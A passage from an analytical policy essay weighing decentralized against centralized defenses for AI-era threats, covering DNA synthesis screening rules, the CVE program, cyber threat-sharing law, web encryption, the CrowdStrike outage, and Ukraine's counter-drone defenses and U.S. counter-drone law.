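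Even much higher coverage could protect very little, because screening is a weakest-link defense. Coverage of 95% is worthless against a dangerous buyer who knows which suppliers make up the other 5%. If the buyer can't tell, the result depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose a share *s* of many suppliers screen perfectly, the buyer picks suppliers at random and keeps trying, and each refusal has a probability *r* of leading the authorities to stop the buyer. The buyer's chance of eventually succeeding is

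(1 − *s*) / (1 − *s*(1 − *r*))

| Suppliers that screen | Refusals never lead to a stop | Half of refusals do | 90% of refusals do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 33% | 22% |
| 95% | 100% | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| 99% | 100% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

These figures are illustrative, but they show that a refusal by itself does not stop a persistent buyer. Coverage becomes valuable when suppliers report suspicious orders to someone who can act, and when buyers can't tell which suppliers screen. This uncertainty is one of Sentinel Bio's goals. If screening were the only defense, even the best figure in the table, 1.1%, would be far too high a leak rate with thousands of capable actors.

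### From honor system to federal rule

The American government's first strong lever was its own money. A 2024 framework required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, and the replacement arrived on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy, known as NSTM-6. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction.)

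Under a policy that takes full effect in October 2027, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. The software will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which is the most important step in the table above. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

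The policy is closer to a market chokepoint than to a general mandate, because the government acts as a very large customer. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could revise the policy, and NIST has to do its part only if funding is available.

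Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend the duty to suppliers in general. Support is unusually broad. An open letter published in GEN, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), called for a mandate, and ChinaTalk lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its backers. But in mid-November NTI was still hoping for a law early in the next Congress.

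The European Commission proposed screening duties in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also discusses initiatives in the United Kingdom and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers. The rules wouldn't spread this way to suppliers that don't need the American market. ChinaTalk proposes putting screening on the agenda of talks between the United States and China, since it places little burden on AI developers and neither country has a strong reason to oppose it.

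Screening doesn't restrict who may have an AI model, so it isn't central control as defined here. But a supplier that refuses a customer is deciding who may have a dangerous material, and under NSTM-6 a federal agency maintains the list of what counts as dangerous. So for this threat, premise 4 holds only if "central power" means power over AI.

### A shared list of software flaws

When a researcher finds a flaw in a program, the software maker, the companies that sell security tools and a clinic that uses the program all need to know they are talking about the same flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly reported flaw a number, which security tools use to match a warning to the software on a customer's machines.

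MITRE, an American nonprofit, has run the program since 1999. The US government pays for it through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Much of the work is already decentralized, because MITRE and CISA authorize many other organizations, including software makers, to assign numbers. Using the catalogue is voluntary, but almost everybody does, so its failure would affect defenders all over the world.

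That nearly happened in April 2025, when MITRE warned in a letter that its contract was about to end. MITRE expected an interruption to weaken national flaw databases, the response to attacks and critical infrastructure, according to Tweakers' *Beheer van CVE-bugs komt in gevaar door verlopen contract met Mitre Corporation*. Engadget's *Database for cybersecurity vulnerabilities secures last-minute government funding* reported that CISA extended the contract by 11 months on the day the money was due to run out. No numbers were lost, but a volunteer in Brazil and a bank in Germany came within hours of losing a basic tool because a contract in Washington had nearly lapsed.

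The scare prompted people to build alternatives. Members of the CVE board announced a foundation to make the program independent of a single government, and the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own database of flaws. A second database is a useful backup if it can take over the same numbering. If each database numbered the same flaw differently, defenders would have to work out which warnings matched, which is the problem CVE was meant to solve.

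In March 2026 CISA said it would keep funding the CVE program, but ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reported that even the program's board couldn't see the new contract. A planned amendment to the 2027 defense bill would put CISA's role into law, according to *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Officials replied that rigid rules could make the program slower to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law would make the program harder to abandon by accident, but also harder to move elsewhere.

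AI is helping people find flaws faster than the program can describe them well. The catalogue had added more than 67,000 records in 2026 by mid-September, and ITPro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 for the full year. One of the organizations authorized to number flaws told ITPro that some get a number almost immediately while others wait weeks or months. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes an expert who says that a large and growing share of new records don't identify the affected software in machine-readable form. Automatic scanners may therefore miss flaws that the catalogue lists. CISA has published a plan to improve the records, but some specialists doubt that an agency facing budget cuts should still be in charge.

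### Sharing warnings

A company under attack often learns something that could protect others, such as the address the attack came from. Many industries have an information-sharing and analysis center, where members report what they have seen and warn each other. Private members usually pay dues. The center for American state and local governments relied on federal money until the autumn of 2025, when CISA stopped the funding and the center began to charge for membership. The governments that could least afford membership probably needed the warnings most.

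Sharing warnings creates a free-rider problem. A company benefits from other companies' warnings, while its own may expose it to lawsuits or embarrass it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that the act shields companies from antitrust claims when they exchange warnings, and from some liability for monitoring their systems. It also keeps shared information out of public-records requests and preserves trade secrets. Federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity. The act does not require anyone to share information, so it is a law that supports a voluntary standard.

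Congress gave the act a ten-year life, and has struggled to renew it:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The act expired as a government shutdown began |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress renewed it until January 30, 2026 |
| February 3, 2026 | After a second, brief lapse, President Trump signed a renewal until September 30 |
| Late September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill extended it until December 11 |

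The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the act through 2035. A coalition of 35 business associations supports the extension, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a free-speech provision, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported. In early December 2026, Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that some senior lawmakers feared the defense bill would fail for the first time in decades because of disputes over its cost and the war with Iran. Another stopgap could keep the act in force for a few more months, as earlier ones did, but Congress had not agreed on one at that point.

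The effect of a longer lapse is uncertain. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), industry groups say the government's new Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which brings companies and agencies together to find and repair flaws quickly, depends on the act's protections. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who broke into American telephone networks. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reported that the first lapse seemed to have only a limited effect on sharing, which suggests habit and trust sustain much of it. That lapse lasted only six weeks, though, so it shows little about what companies would do if they stopped expecting Congress to restore their protection.

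The United States has also tried to make reporting mandatory, with a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. More than four years later, the requirement is still not in effect. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) says that CISA sent the final rule for White House review on October 1, after complaints about cost and overlap with other reporting rules, and that the review was continuing in November.

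### How most of the web became encrypted

Encryption stops people on the same network from reading or altering what passes between a browser and a website. To use it, a site needs a certificate from an organization called a certificate authority. The certificate shows that the browser has reached the real site. Until the mid-2010s, site owners usually had to pay for certificates and renew them by hand, so many small sites didn't have them.

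Probably few defenses have reached as many poor organizations as cheaply as Let's Encrypt, a service run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group. It began issuing free website certificates in 2015. Its software checks that the applicant controls the site, then issues and renews the certificate automatically. Donors and corporate sponsors, including browser makers, fund it. By its own count, in early 2020 it served about 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and a yearly budget of $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site.

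Browser makers pressed site owners to encrypt. Google began to favor encrypted sites slightly in search results in 2014, and in July 2018 its Chrome browser began labeling every unencrypted page "Not secure". The encrypted share of pages loaded by Firefox users rose from about 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020. Nobody can say how much of the rise came from the free certificates and how much from the warnings. The two probably depended on each other, since a warning is more effective if the site's owner can fix the problem for free.

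No state ordered any of this, so it is the best case for premise 4. But it gave the browser makers great power. They decide which authorities their browsers trust, and a certificate is useless if browsers don't trust the authority that issued it. In 2017 Google and Mozilla announced that they would stop trusting certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, after finding that it had issued some improperly. Symantec then sold its certificate business. In 2019 a vote among authorities and browser makers rejected a plan to shorten the maximum life of certificates. Apple then said that its Safari browser would reject new certificates lasting more than 398 days, and the whole industry had to follow.

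Those decisions were probably good for security, because a careless authority endangers every site on the web. But nobody elected the people who made them, and a site can't realistically tell its visitors to use another browser. The browser makers' power is narrower than a government's, because they can't arrest anyone and there are several of them, but in practice any one of the largest can impose its rule on everybody.

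Let's Encrypt has also become so large that its mistakes can disrupt many sites. In 2020 it found a bug in its checks and planned to cancel about three million certificates within days, as the industry's rules required. When it realized that this would break many sites, it left more than a million of the certificates in place. A small certificate authority could have followed the rules with much less disruption.

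### When the shared defense fails

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that watches Windows computers for attacks. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the computers by hand, one at a time.

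Those computers were less than 1% of the world's Windows machines, but the damage was large because CrowdStrike's customers included many organizations that other people depend on. Nobody had appointed the company to protect them. Each customer had made a reasonable choice to buy a well-regarded product, but so many chose the same one that a single fault made their systems fail together. Defense can therefore become centralized even when each organization chooses its own.

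CrowdStrike has since said that it releases such updates in stages and gives customers more control over when to install them. If the faulty update had first gone to 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed before the company noticed. But the other 99% have to wait for protection, and attackers may use a newly published flaw within a day or two. Waiting a few hours between stages would probably be worthwhile, since the 2024 failure appeared almost immediately and finding it wouldn't have required a long delay.

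A hospital group can also protect itself by using two suppliers. If it runs one product on half of its computers and a second on the rest, a bad update should leave half working. But the group has to pay for staff who understand both products, and an intruder needs to defeat only the weaker one to get in. Small organizations probably can't afford this, so they depend more on the larger supplier's own precautions.

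### What defense asks of government

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to restriction, but they admit that resilience is harder for governments to carry out. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that it requires action and investment by "a much wider set of actors than nonproliferation does". A government must pass laws, find money, get its agencies to cooperate, build early-warning systems and spread information quickly to people who can use it. They think the US government is bad at these tasks because decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have weakened it. Restriction is therefore tempting, since a president can often impose it alone and it burdens only a few companies.

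The events of 2026 support them. The June order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models required only a single letter. The sharing act has wide support and costs little, yet Congress failed for more than a year to renew it long-term. The DNA policy came 15 months late, and the incident-reporting rule has taken over four years.

However, this comparison makes restriction look better than it is, because a restriction is much easier to announce than to keep working. The plan by Hendrycks and his co-authors would need chip licenses, inspectors and the agreement of rival states. Kapoor and Narayanan note that nuclear nonproliferation took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. An incompetent government is unlikely to be good at either restriction or defense, so it is more useful to compare how much protection remains when each is done badly. If half of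 a country's hospitals improve their security, those hospitals are safer. Keeping a model's weights from half of the people who want them may achieve little, because the other half can publish them.

Other advocates of defense also ask for a lot of coordination. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) wants AI systems that detect and stop attacks, and says that building them will take deliberate effort. He proposes a coalition of standard-setters, security agencies and industry to test the systems, with public help for small utilities, schools and local governments.

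Defense also needs funding. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) says that incentives for private companies to build tools against weapons of mass destruction are "lacking or absent" because the benefits go to everyone. It suggests a global tax on AI products based on how much each could contribute to such weapons, with credits for companies that help defenders. This would raise money and reward caution, but it would also require some body to judge the danger of every important model and charge for it worldwide, which is more central power than any of the institutions above have.

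For much of this work, government lacks money and competence rather than authority. It could fund the CVE catalogue for ten years, or pay for a small town's membership of a sharing center, without any new power over anybody. Premise 4 is therefore compatible with a more capable state, though supporters who hoped that defense would need less government will be disappointed.

### Whether d/acc can accept these institutions

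Buterin's soft pause depends on three international bodies, so it would be odd for him to reject a numbering scheme. A strict reading of his program, though, would rule out mandatory DNA screening and give reason to distrust the browser makers.

The best reply for d/acc is that coordination is safe if it is open, plural and limited to one task. Openness lets outsiders see what the coordinator does, and plurality gives them somewhere else to go. Limiting the coordinator to one task means that whoever captures it gains little else. The existing institutions meet these conditions unevenly:

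| | Open | Plural | Limited to one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening under NSTM-6 | Partly, because some secrecy helps | Many suppliers, one federal standard-setter | Yes |
| CVE | Records yes, funding contract no | Many organizations assign numbers, one government pays | Yes |
| Threat sharing | Mostly to members | Many centers | Yes, for federal use of the information |
| Browser makers' rules | Yes | A few companies | No, since the same companies have other interests in the web |

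CVE could meet all three conditions fairly easily. Several governments and companies could share the cost, publish the contract and keep using one numbering system. If one stopped paying, the others could keep funding it. Threat sharing can't be fully open because attackers would read the warnings too, but a member who distrusts one center can often join another.

DNA screening is a harder case, because disclosing which suppliers screen would help attackers find those that don't, and a choice among standards is dangerous if buyers can choose the most lenient. The d/acc supporter therefore has to rely mainly on the third condition. NIST could decide which sequences should be checked and which screening tools work, but it would have no say over what else a laboratory does or which AI model it uses. That limits its power, and an independent body could audit its list of sequences confidentially.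 But NIST would still be a central authority, and private suppliers would have to obey it if Congress passed a general law. A defense against engineered pandemics that relies on screening needs such an authority, and needs other countries to have one too.

Limits can also weaken an institution. An expiry date is a natural safeguard against permanent power, and Congress gave the sharing act one in 2015. The deadline forced a debate, but it also let one senator hold up protections that most of his colleagues wanted to keep. Congress could get most of the benefit with less risk by letting an expired authority continue for a fixed period, perhaps a year, while it decides whether to renew it.

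## Cheap AI-guided drones: local defense or control of parts

The war in Ukraine is a test of defense against a physical threat, and it has produced far more data than exist on engineered pandemics. Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones at Ukraine from January to October 2026, according to a count by the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua in *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026). Most were either Shahed-type drones, which explode on impact, or decoys meant to draw fire.

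AI guidance makes drones harder to stop by jamming. A jammer drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position. A drone that steers with its own camera and computer can keep flying without either, so defenders have to hit it or block its path. AI could also let one person direct many drones at once.

The Ukrainian data provide little evidence about such swarms, because most Shahed-type drones fly to coordinates set before launch and the Ukrainian pilots who chase them still steer mostly by hand. One of their commanders said in Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026) that AI features are nice but sometimes don't work.

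### The cost of stopping one drone

The cost-exchange ratio is the defender's cost per drone stopped, counting misses, divided by the attacker's cost per drone. If an interceptor costs *c* and stops its target with probability *s*, and the attacking drone costs *d*, the ratio is

*c* / (*s* × *d*)

Above 1, the defender spends more on stopping each drone than the attacker spent on it.

A Shahed attack drone costs Russia about $35,000, according to *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute. A Patriot PAC-3 MSE missile costs $5.3 million in the US Army's 2027 budget request, and the Navy's version costs $4.05 million in the Navy's request, according to The War Zone's *Patriot PAC-3 Missiles To Arm Navy Arleigh Burke Class Destroyers*. A typical Ukrainian interceptor drone costs about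 $2,300, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026), or $3,000 to $5,000, according to Military Times.

The success rate of interceptor drones is less certain. President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed in late 2025 that they succeed more than 60% of the time. But in February 2026 they flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed just over 1,500 drones, a success rate of about 24% per sortie.

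| Interceptor | Price | Success rate | Cost per drone stopped | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $5.3 million | 100% (assumed) | $5.3 million | 151 |
| Interceptor drone | $2,300 | 60% | $3,800 | 0.11 |
| Interceptor drone | $2,300 | 24% | $9,700 | 0.28 |
| Interceptor drone | $5,000 | 24% | $21,000 | 0.60 |

Using the lower success rate probably overstates the cost, because an interceptor that finds no target may be able to return and fly again. Interceptor drones cost less than the Shaheds they destroy, but they may not cost less than a decoy made of foam and plywood, and decoys make up about a third of Russia's mass attacks.

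The ratio leaves out the cost of radar and crews, and the value of whatever the drone would have hit. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* argues that an interceptor's cost should be compared with the loss it prevents. By that standard, a $5.3 million missile that saves a power station is well worth its price. But there aren't enough Patriot missiles to use this way. Just Security reports that Lockheed Martin built about 600 PAC-3 missiles in a year, while Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months. Ukraine says it made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025.

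### Microphones, gun crews and interceptors

Ukraine uses sound to detect drones. Two engineers had the idea of mounting a mobile phone and microphones two meters above the ground, according to ITC.ua's *In Ukraine, 9,500 phones detect Shaheds by sound*. The resulting network, Sky Fortress, has about 9,500 sensors. SOFX's *Ukraine's innovative Sky Fortress system successfully counters Russian drones* gives a price of $400 to $500 per sensor, so all of them together cost less than one Patriot missile at the Army's price. Euromaidan Press' *“It’s crazy!” NATO marvels at Ukraine’s cheap acoustic sensor system* cites a NATO official's much higher figure of just under €50 million for covering the whole country with acoustic sensors, which may include equipment or services beyond the 9,500 phones.

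The sensors emit no signal, so an enemy has trouble finding or jamming them. NATO JALLC's *UAS acoustic sensor systems for artillery and drone threat detection* (2026) notes that losing a few does limited harm because the others keep working and replacements are cheap.

The microphone network sends each drone's path to tablets carried by mobile gun crews. General James Hecker, then commander of US air forces in Europe, said that a person with six hours of training could shoot the drones down. SOFX reports that Ukraine stopped 80 of the 84 drones in one attack. That was an early success against slower drones, and it depended on the guns as well as the microphones.

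Interceptor drones have since become a major part of the defense. According to Ukraine's air force, they accounted for a third of the aerial targets the country destroyed by early 2026. Ukraine's commander-in-chief credited them with more than 70% of the Shaheds brought down around Kyiv in February. Ukrainians also hang nets over roads near the front. Nets can catch small drones without a pilot or advance warning, but they are much less useful against Shaheds, which carry far more explosive.

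### Russia's switch to jets

Ukraine's drone interception rate peaked at around 95% in May 2026, when Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones, according to the Kyiv Independent. Russia then began replacing its propeller-driven drones with jet-powered ones. An ordinary Shahed drone flies at up to about 185 kilometers per hour, while the new models can reach 500 or 600, too fast for most interceptor drones and gun crews.

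The figures below show how Ukraine's air defense has performed since then. UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors are already shooting down more than half of jet-powered "Shaheds"* (2026) relays the September figures from the Ukrainian publication Defense Express. The rest come from Ukraine's General Staff, through UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs* and UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

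| Period in 2026 | Ordinary drones stopped | Jet drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| September | Over 90% | 55% |
| October | 89% | 66% |
| November 1–10 | 91% | 83% |
| November 22–28 | 91% | 77% |

All these numbers come from Ukraine, one side in the war, and the November figures for ordinary drones include decoys. Still, Ukraine has little obvious reason to invent the drop in its own success after May.

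In October, about 1,600 of 6,473 attack drones got through. If the 95% rate held throughout May, fewer than 400 got through that month, although Russia launched more drones than in October. Jets are more expensive and harder to build, and UNN's *Jet-powered "Geran-4" proved to be more expensive and has a shorter range* gives one new model a range of only 450 kilometers. But for several months, the switch to jets was effective against a defense that had been stopping nearly every drone.

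Texty.org.ua's journalists blame Ukraine's leaders for not anticipating the jets. An engineer on one interceptor program told Kyiv Independent that his team had advance warning because the jets were introduced slowly, and that it already had prototypes fast enough to catch them. Both accounts can be true, because someone must still order thousands of copies of a prototype and train crews before it can protect anyone.

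Ukraine stopped a much higher share of jet drones by November, but cheap local defenses may not be the main reason. The General Staff said that fighter aircraft played a key role against them, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. Fighters such as F-16s are among the most centralized parts of a country's defense.

### What Ukraine kept central

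Ukraine spreads its defenses across thousands of places but coordinates them centrally. A central computer analyzes the sensor data, and a shared battlefield system called Mission Control combines it with radar tracks to guide interceptor pilots. Without the combined data, many pilots wouldn't know where to fly.

Military units can order interceptors directly from manufacturers through an online marketplace, so they can choose what works for them. The state also buys interceptors in bulk through its procurement agencies, as *Ukraine doubles supplies of interceptor drones for air defense* (2026) describes.

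Ukraine's closest thing to decentralized defense is a program that lets companies protect their own sites. By August 2026, 51 companies had joined, and crews from four of them were on duty and had shot down more than 50 Shahed drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s private air defense has quadrupled since spring*. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine lets companies build their own air defense* explains that these crews can't fire until the Defense Ministry gives them a target and permission. This makes sense when friendly aircraft share the sky. Ukraine's results are therefore evidence for cheap, widely distributed weapons under a common command, but only weak evidence for owners acting independently.

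Blocking an attacker's access to a shared system can also disconnect defenders. In February 2026, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX cut off the Starlink internet terminals that Russian forces were using without permission. This also disconnected some Ukrainian units, and Ukrainian forces on parts of the front temporarily could not intercept drones.

### Controlling the parts

Governments could instead try to keep attackers from getting drones or the parts to build them. International agreements are a weak basis for this. The Missile Technology Control Regime, in which 35 countries coordinate their export rules, applies its strictest rules to systems that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. A Shahed flies farther but carries much less, so looser rules apply. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers dual-use goods, including some electronics and sensors. Each member enforces the rules through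 its own laws. Russia belongs to both groups, and China and Iran belong to neither.

Since September 2023, China has required export licenses for some drones, engines and other equipment, and it forbids exports of civilian drones for military use. Yet Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia's Geran-4 jet drone has a Chinese engine and foreign electronics, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Releases Data on Russia’s New ‘Geran-4’ Jet Drone* (2026). This doesn't show whether China licensed the engines or someone evaded the rules.

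Western sanctions ban the export of many drone components to Russia, but large numbers still get there. Zelensky said that the roughly 500 drones in one night's attack in October 2025 contained about 100,000 foreign-made parts, or some 200 each. Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026) reports that Russia made about 2,800 Shahed-type drones in 2023 and was making 5,800 a month by 2026. That is a 25-fold increase in the monthly rate. These figures don't measure how many parts the sanctions stopped or how much they raised Russia's costs, but the sanctions clearly did not prevent mass production.

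Civilian drone parts are hard to control because the same motors, cameras and chips may also go into harmless products such as toys, cars or phones. A trader in a third country can also buy the parts and send them on. AI guidance is hard to control too, because it can run on chips far weaker than those that AI export controls cover, and anyone who has the software can copy it.

Small jet engines are probably a better target for restrictions, because they have fewer makers and fewer civilian uses. Restricting them would also help defenders against the drones that cheap interceptors are worst at stopping. But keeping the engines out of Russia's drones would require China's cooperation.

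The United States restricts foreign-made drones mainly to reduce spying and dependence on Chinese suppliers. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its "Covered List" of products it considers a national security risk. New models on the list can't get the approval they need for sale. In July 2026, the FCC was considering further limits on parts from listed companies, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). These rules may reduce spying and dependence, but they do little to stop an attacker from using an American drone or an older foreign one. Almost 800,000 drones are already registered in the country.

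Controls on parts are more likely to hinder an attacker who needs many drones than one who needs a few. Russia planned to build about 60,000 strike drones in 2026, according to United24 Media's *Russia could soon produce 500 Shahed and jet drones daily* (2026), so even imperfect controls that delay shipments could reduce its output. A terrorist who needs three drones can avoid those controls by buying finished ones in a shop.

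### Who may stop a drone over a stadium

Until December 2025, only federal agencies in the United States had explicit legal authority to shoot down, jam or hack a drone, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats*, which also lists attempts to use drones against power stations in Pennsylvania and Tennessee. In June 2026, officials said they had foiled a planned drone attack on a sports event on the White House lawn, as Mondaq's *Drones And National Security* (2026) reports.

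The SAFER SKIES Act also gave state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies this authority. An interim rule, in force since July 2026, divides it into two levels. Officers can qualify online to detect and track drones and warn their operators, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). To disable or seize a drone, they need in-person training at an FBI center in Huntsville, Alabama, and may use only approved technology. An officer with only the online qualification can't stop a drone, even in an emergency.

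Few officers have the training. *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reports that the center had trained people from 46 agencies by July 2026. The country has roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies. In October, 29 governors asked for more training, according to *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (Walsh, 2026). Crenshaw and Roberti want the government to keep one curriculum but teach it in more places. That would let more agencies stop drones without weakening the central standard.

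Airports, stadium owners and power companies still generally have to call someone else to stop a drone. A drone is legally an aircraft, so shooting it down can be a federal crime, and communications law forbids deliberate interference with licensed radio signals. These laws protect people nearby, because a bullet or a falling drone can hit a spectator and a jammer can block emergency calls.

Even police jamming is in dispute. The FCC gave qualifying agencies permission to jam for 180 days from July 2, 2026. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC to add protections against interference and argued that the agency had no power to exempt local police from the jamming ban, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

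Senator Tom Cotton has proposed a bill that would let some private owners stop drones after federal training and certification. According to CBS News' *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped*, it would cover at least nuclear plants, key electrical substations and grid control centers, and provide $250 million over five years for equipment. Blanco explains for the Chamber that the SAFER SKIES Act also requires the Attorney General to report within a year on whether police can fully protect critical infrastructure and, if not, how to give its owners the authority to stop drones.

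Europe has no single rule on who may stop a drone. National laws generally give this power to the police, other state agencies or the armed forces. Private owners face the same two obstacles as in the United States. In Britain, for example, using a jammer without authorization is a crime.

An owner in either place can usually strengthen a roof, put nets around equipment, keep spare parts and arrange for a quick police response. Detection equipment is often allowed too, but using some of it may break privacy or communications laws. Governments reserve the most effective active defenses for officials because one owner's defense can endanger the neighbors. For drones, premise 4 of the argument fails if it means that every owner may defend a site without permission, but it is more plausible if it allows a state to license local defenders, as Ukraine does.

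### If the swarms get much larger

Local defense works best against slow drones that arrive in limited numbers with some warning. Ukraine stops about nine in ten of these, and a country can survive the rest because each drone does limited damage. Local defense works less well against jets, or against a drone launched from a car park beside a stadium with no trained officer on site.

A large enough swarm would overwhelm a local defense that handles small attacks well. Suppose a power station has 20 interceptors, each with a 60% chance of success. If ten drones attack, the station can send two interceptors at each, and on average 1.6 drones get through. If 200 attack, it stops about 12 and the other 188 get through. Russia's largest attacks already involve 600 to 1,000 drones across Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's HUR reveals size of Russia's Geran attack drone stockpile*.

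Even when interceptors cost less than the drones they stop, the defender can have to spend more than the attacker, because the attacker chooses where to strike. A thousand Shaheds cost about $35 million, and stopping them at $9,700 each takes about $9.7 million worth of interceptors. But if the attacker could send them all to any one of 100 sites, and interceptors couldn't move between sites in time, the defender would need $970 million worth, or about 28 times what the attacker spent. Defending only some of the sites would push attacks toward the rest.

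The supply of pilots would also limit defense. If AI let one attacker direct a hundred drones while each interceptor still needed a human pilot, the defender would run out of pilots before it ran out of money. Reliable AI in the interceptors would remove that disadvantage. Lasers would make a large stock of interceptors less important, and Modern War Institute says they could cost only a few dollars per shot.

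Other responses to large swarms require more central authority. Longer-range interceptors could protect many sites at once, but someone would have to decide which sites to save if there weren't enough interceptors for all of them. An air force could also attack drone factories and launch sites. A private owner can do neither, but could shorten the outage after an attack by keeping spare transformers and backup generators.

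## Which threats can be met without central coordination

As the drone war shows, local defense can be good enough for one version of a threat and too weak for another. Five questions help to show how far it will work against a given threat:

1. Is the loss from one success bounded? If it is, a defense can let some attacks through. If it isn't, the defense has to stop practically all of them.
2. Do failures come often enough to learn from? Defenders improve fastest against attacks they see every week.
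3. Can the owner of the target reduce the danger alone? If so, nobody has to wait for a neighbor, a supplier or a government.
4. Does safety depend on the weakest party? If it does, voluntary effort will probably fall short, because somebody will do too little.
5. Can defenses be in place before the capability spreads? If they come three years late, society is exposed for three years.

Answering yes favors decentralized defense on every question except the fourth, where answering no favors it. The answers can't be added up into a score, because an unbounded loss can outweigh four favorable answers.

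### Fraud and ordinary intrusion

Scams that use AI to imitate a relative's voice or write thousands of personal messages in an hour can ruin a family, but they don't threaten a whole country. In April 2025, the FBI reported that it had received about 860,000 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion, a third more than the year before. That total averages about $19,000 per complaint and includes crimes committed without AI.

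The best defense against impersonation is to verify the request through a separate, trusted channel, which works however convincing the fake is. A man who gets an urgent call from his "daughter" can hang up and ring her usual number, and a company can confirm large payments the same way. Software can also help. Buterin gives the example of Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's own phone for suspicious links and rumors. He describes such projects as scattered pilots, but expects a market for them because people will pay to avoid scams.

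Fraud is close to the ideal case for decentralized defense because one victim's mistake rarely exposes anyone else. The main problem is timing, since convincing imitations are already cheap to produce and many people have never heard of the callback rule, which is to verify a request by calling back on a known number.

Ordinary computer intrusion also happens often and usually causes limited losses, but owners depend more on their suppliers. Attackers' tools are improving quickly. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These results came from a version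 with special access for security work.

Like Schneier, Buterin expects developers to win this contest eventually by fixing flaws before release. He thinks some flaws will survive, either because it's hard to specify what people want a program to do or because companies would rather write more code than make less critical software safer. He argues that neither exception applies to flaws that would let an attacker take over a machine that keeps people alive. His evidence is thin, since it includes a trend in bug rates that he got from an AI research tool. His argument also concerns new software, but many hospitals will be using their old machines for years.

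### Power, payments and persuasion

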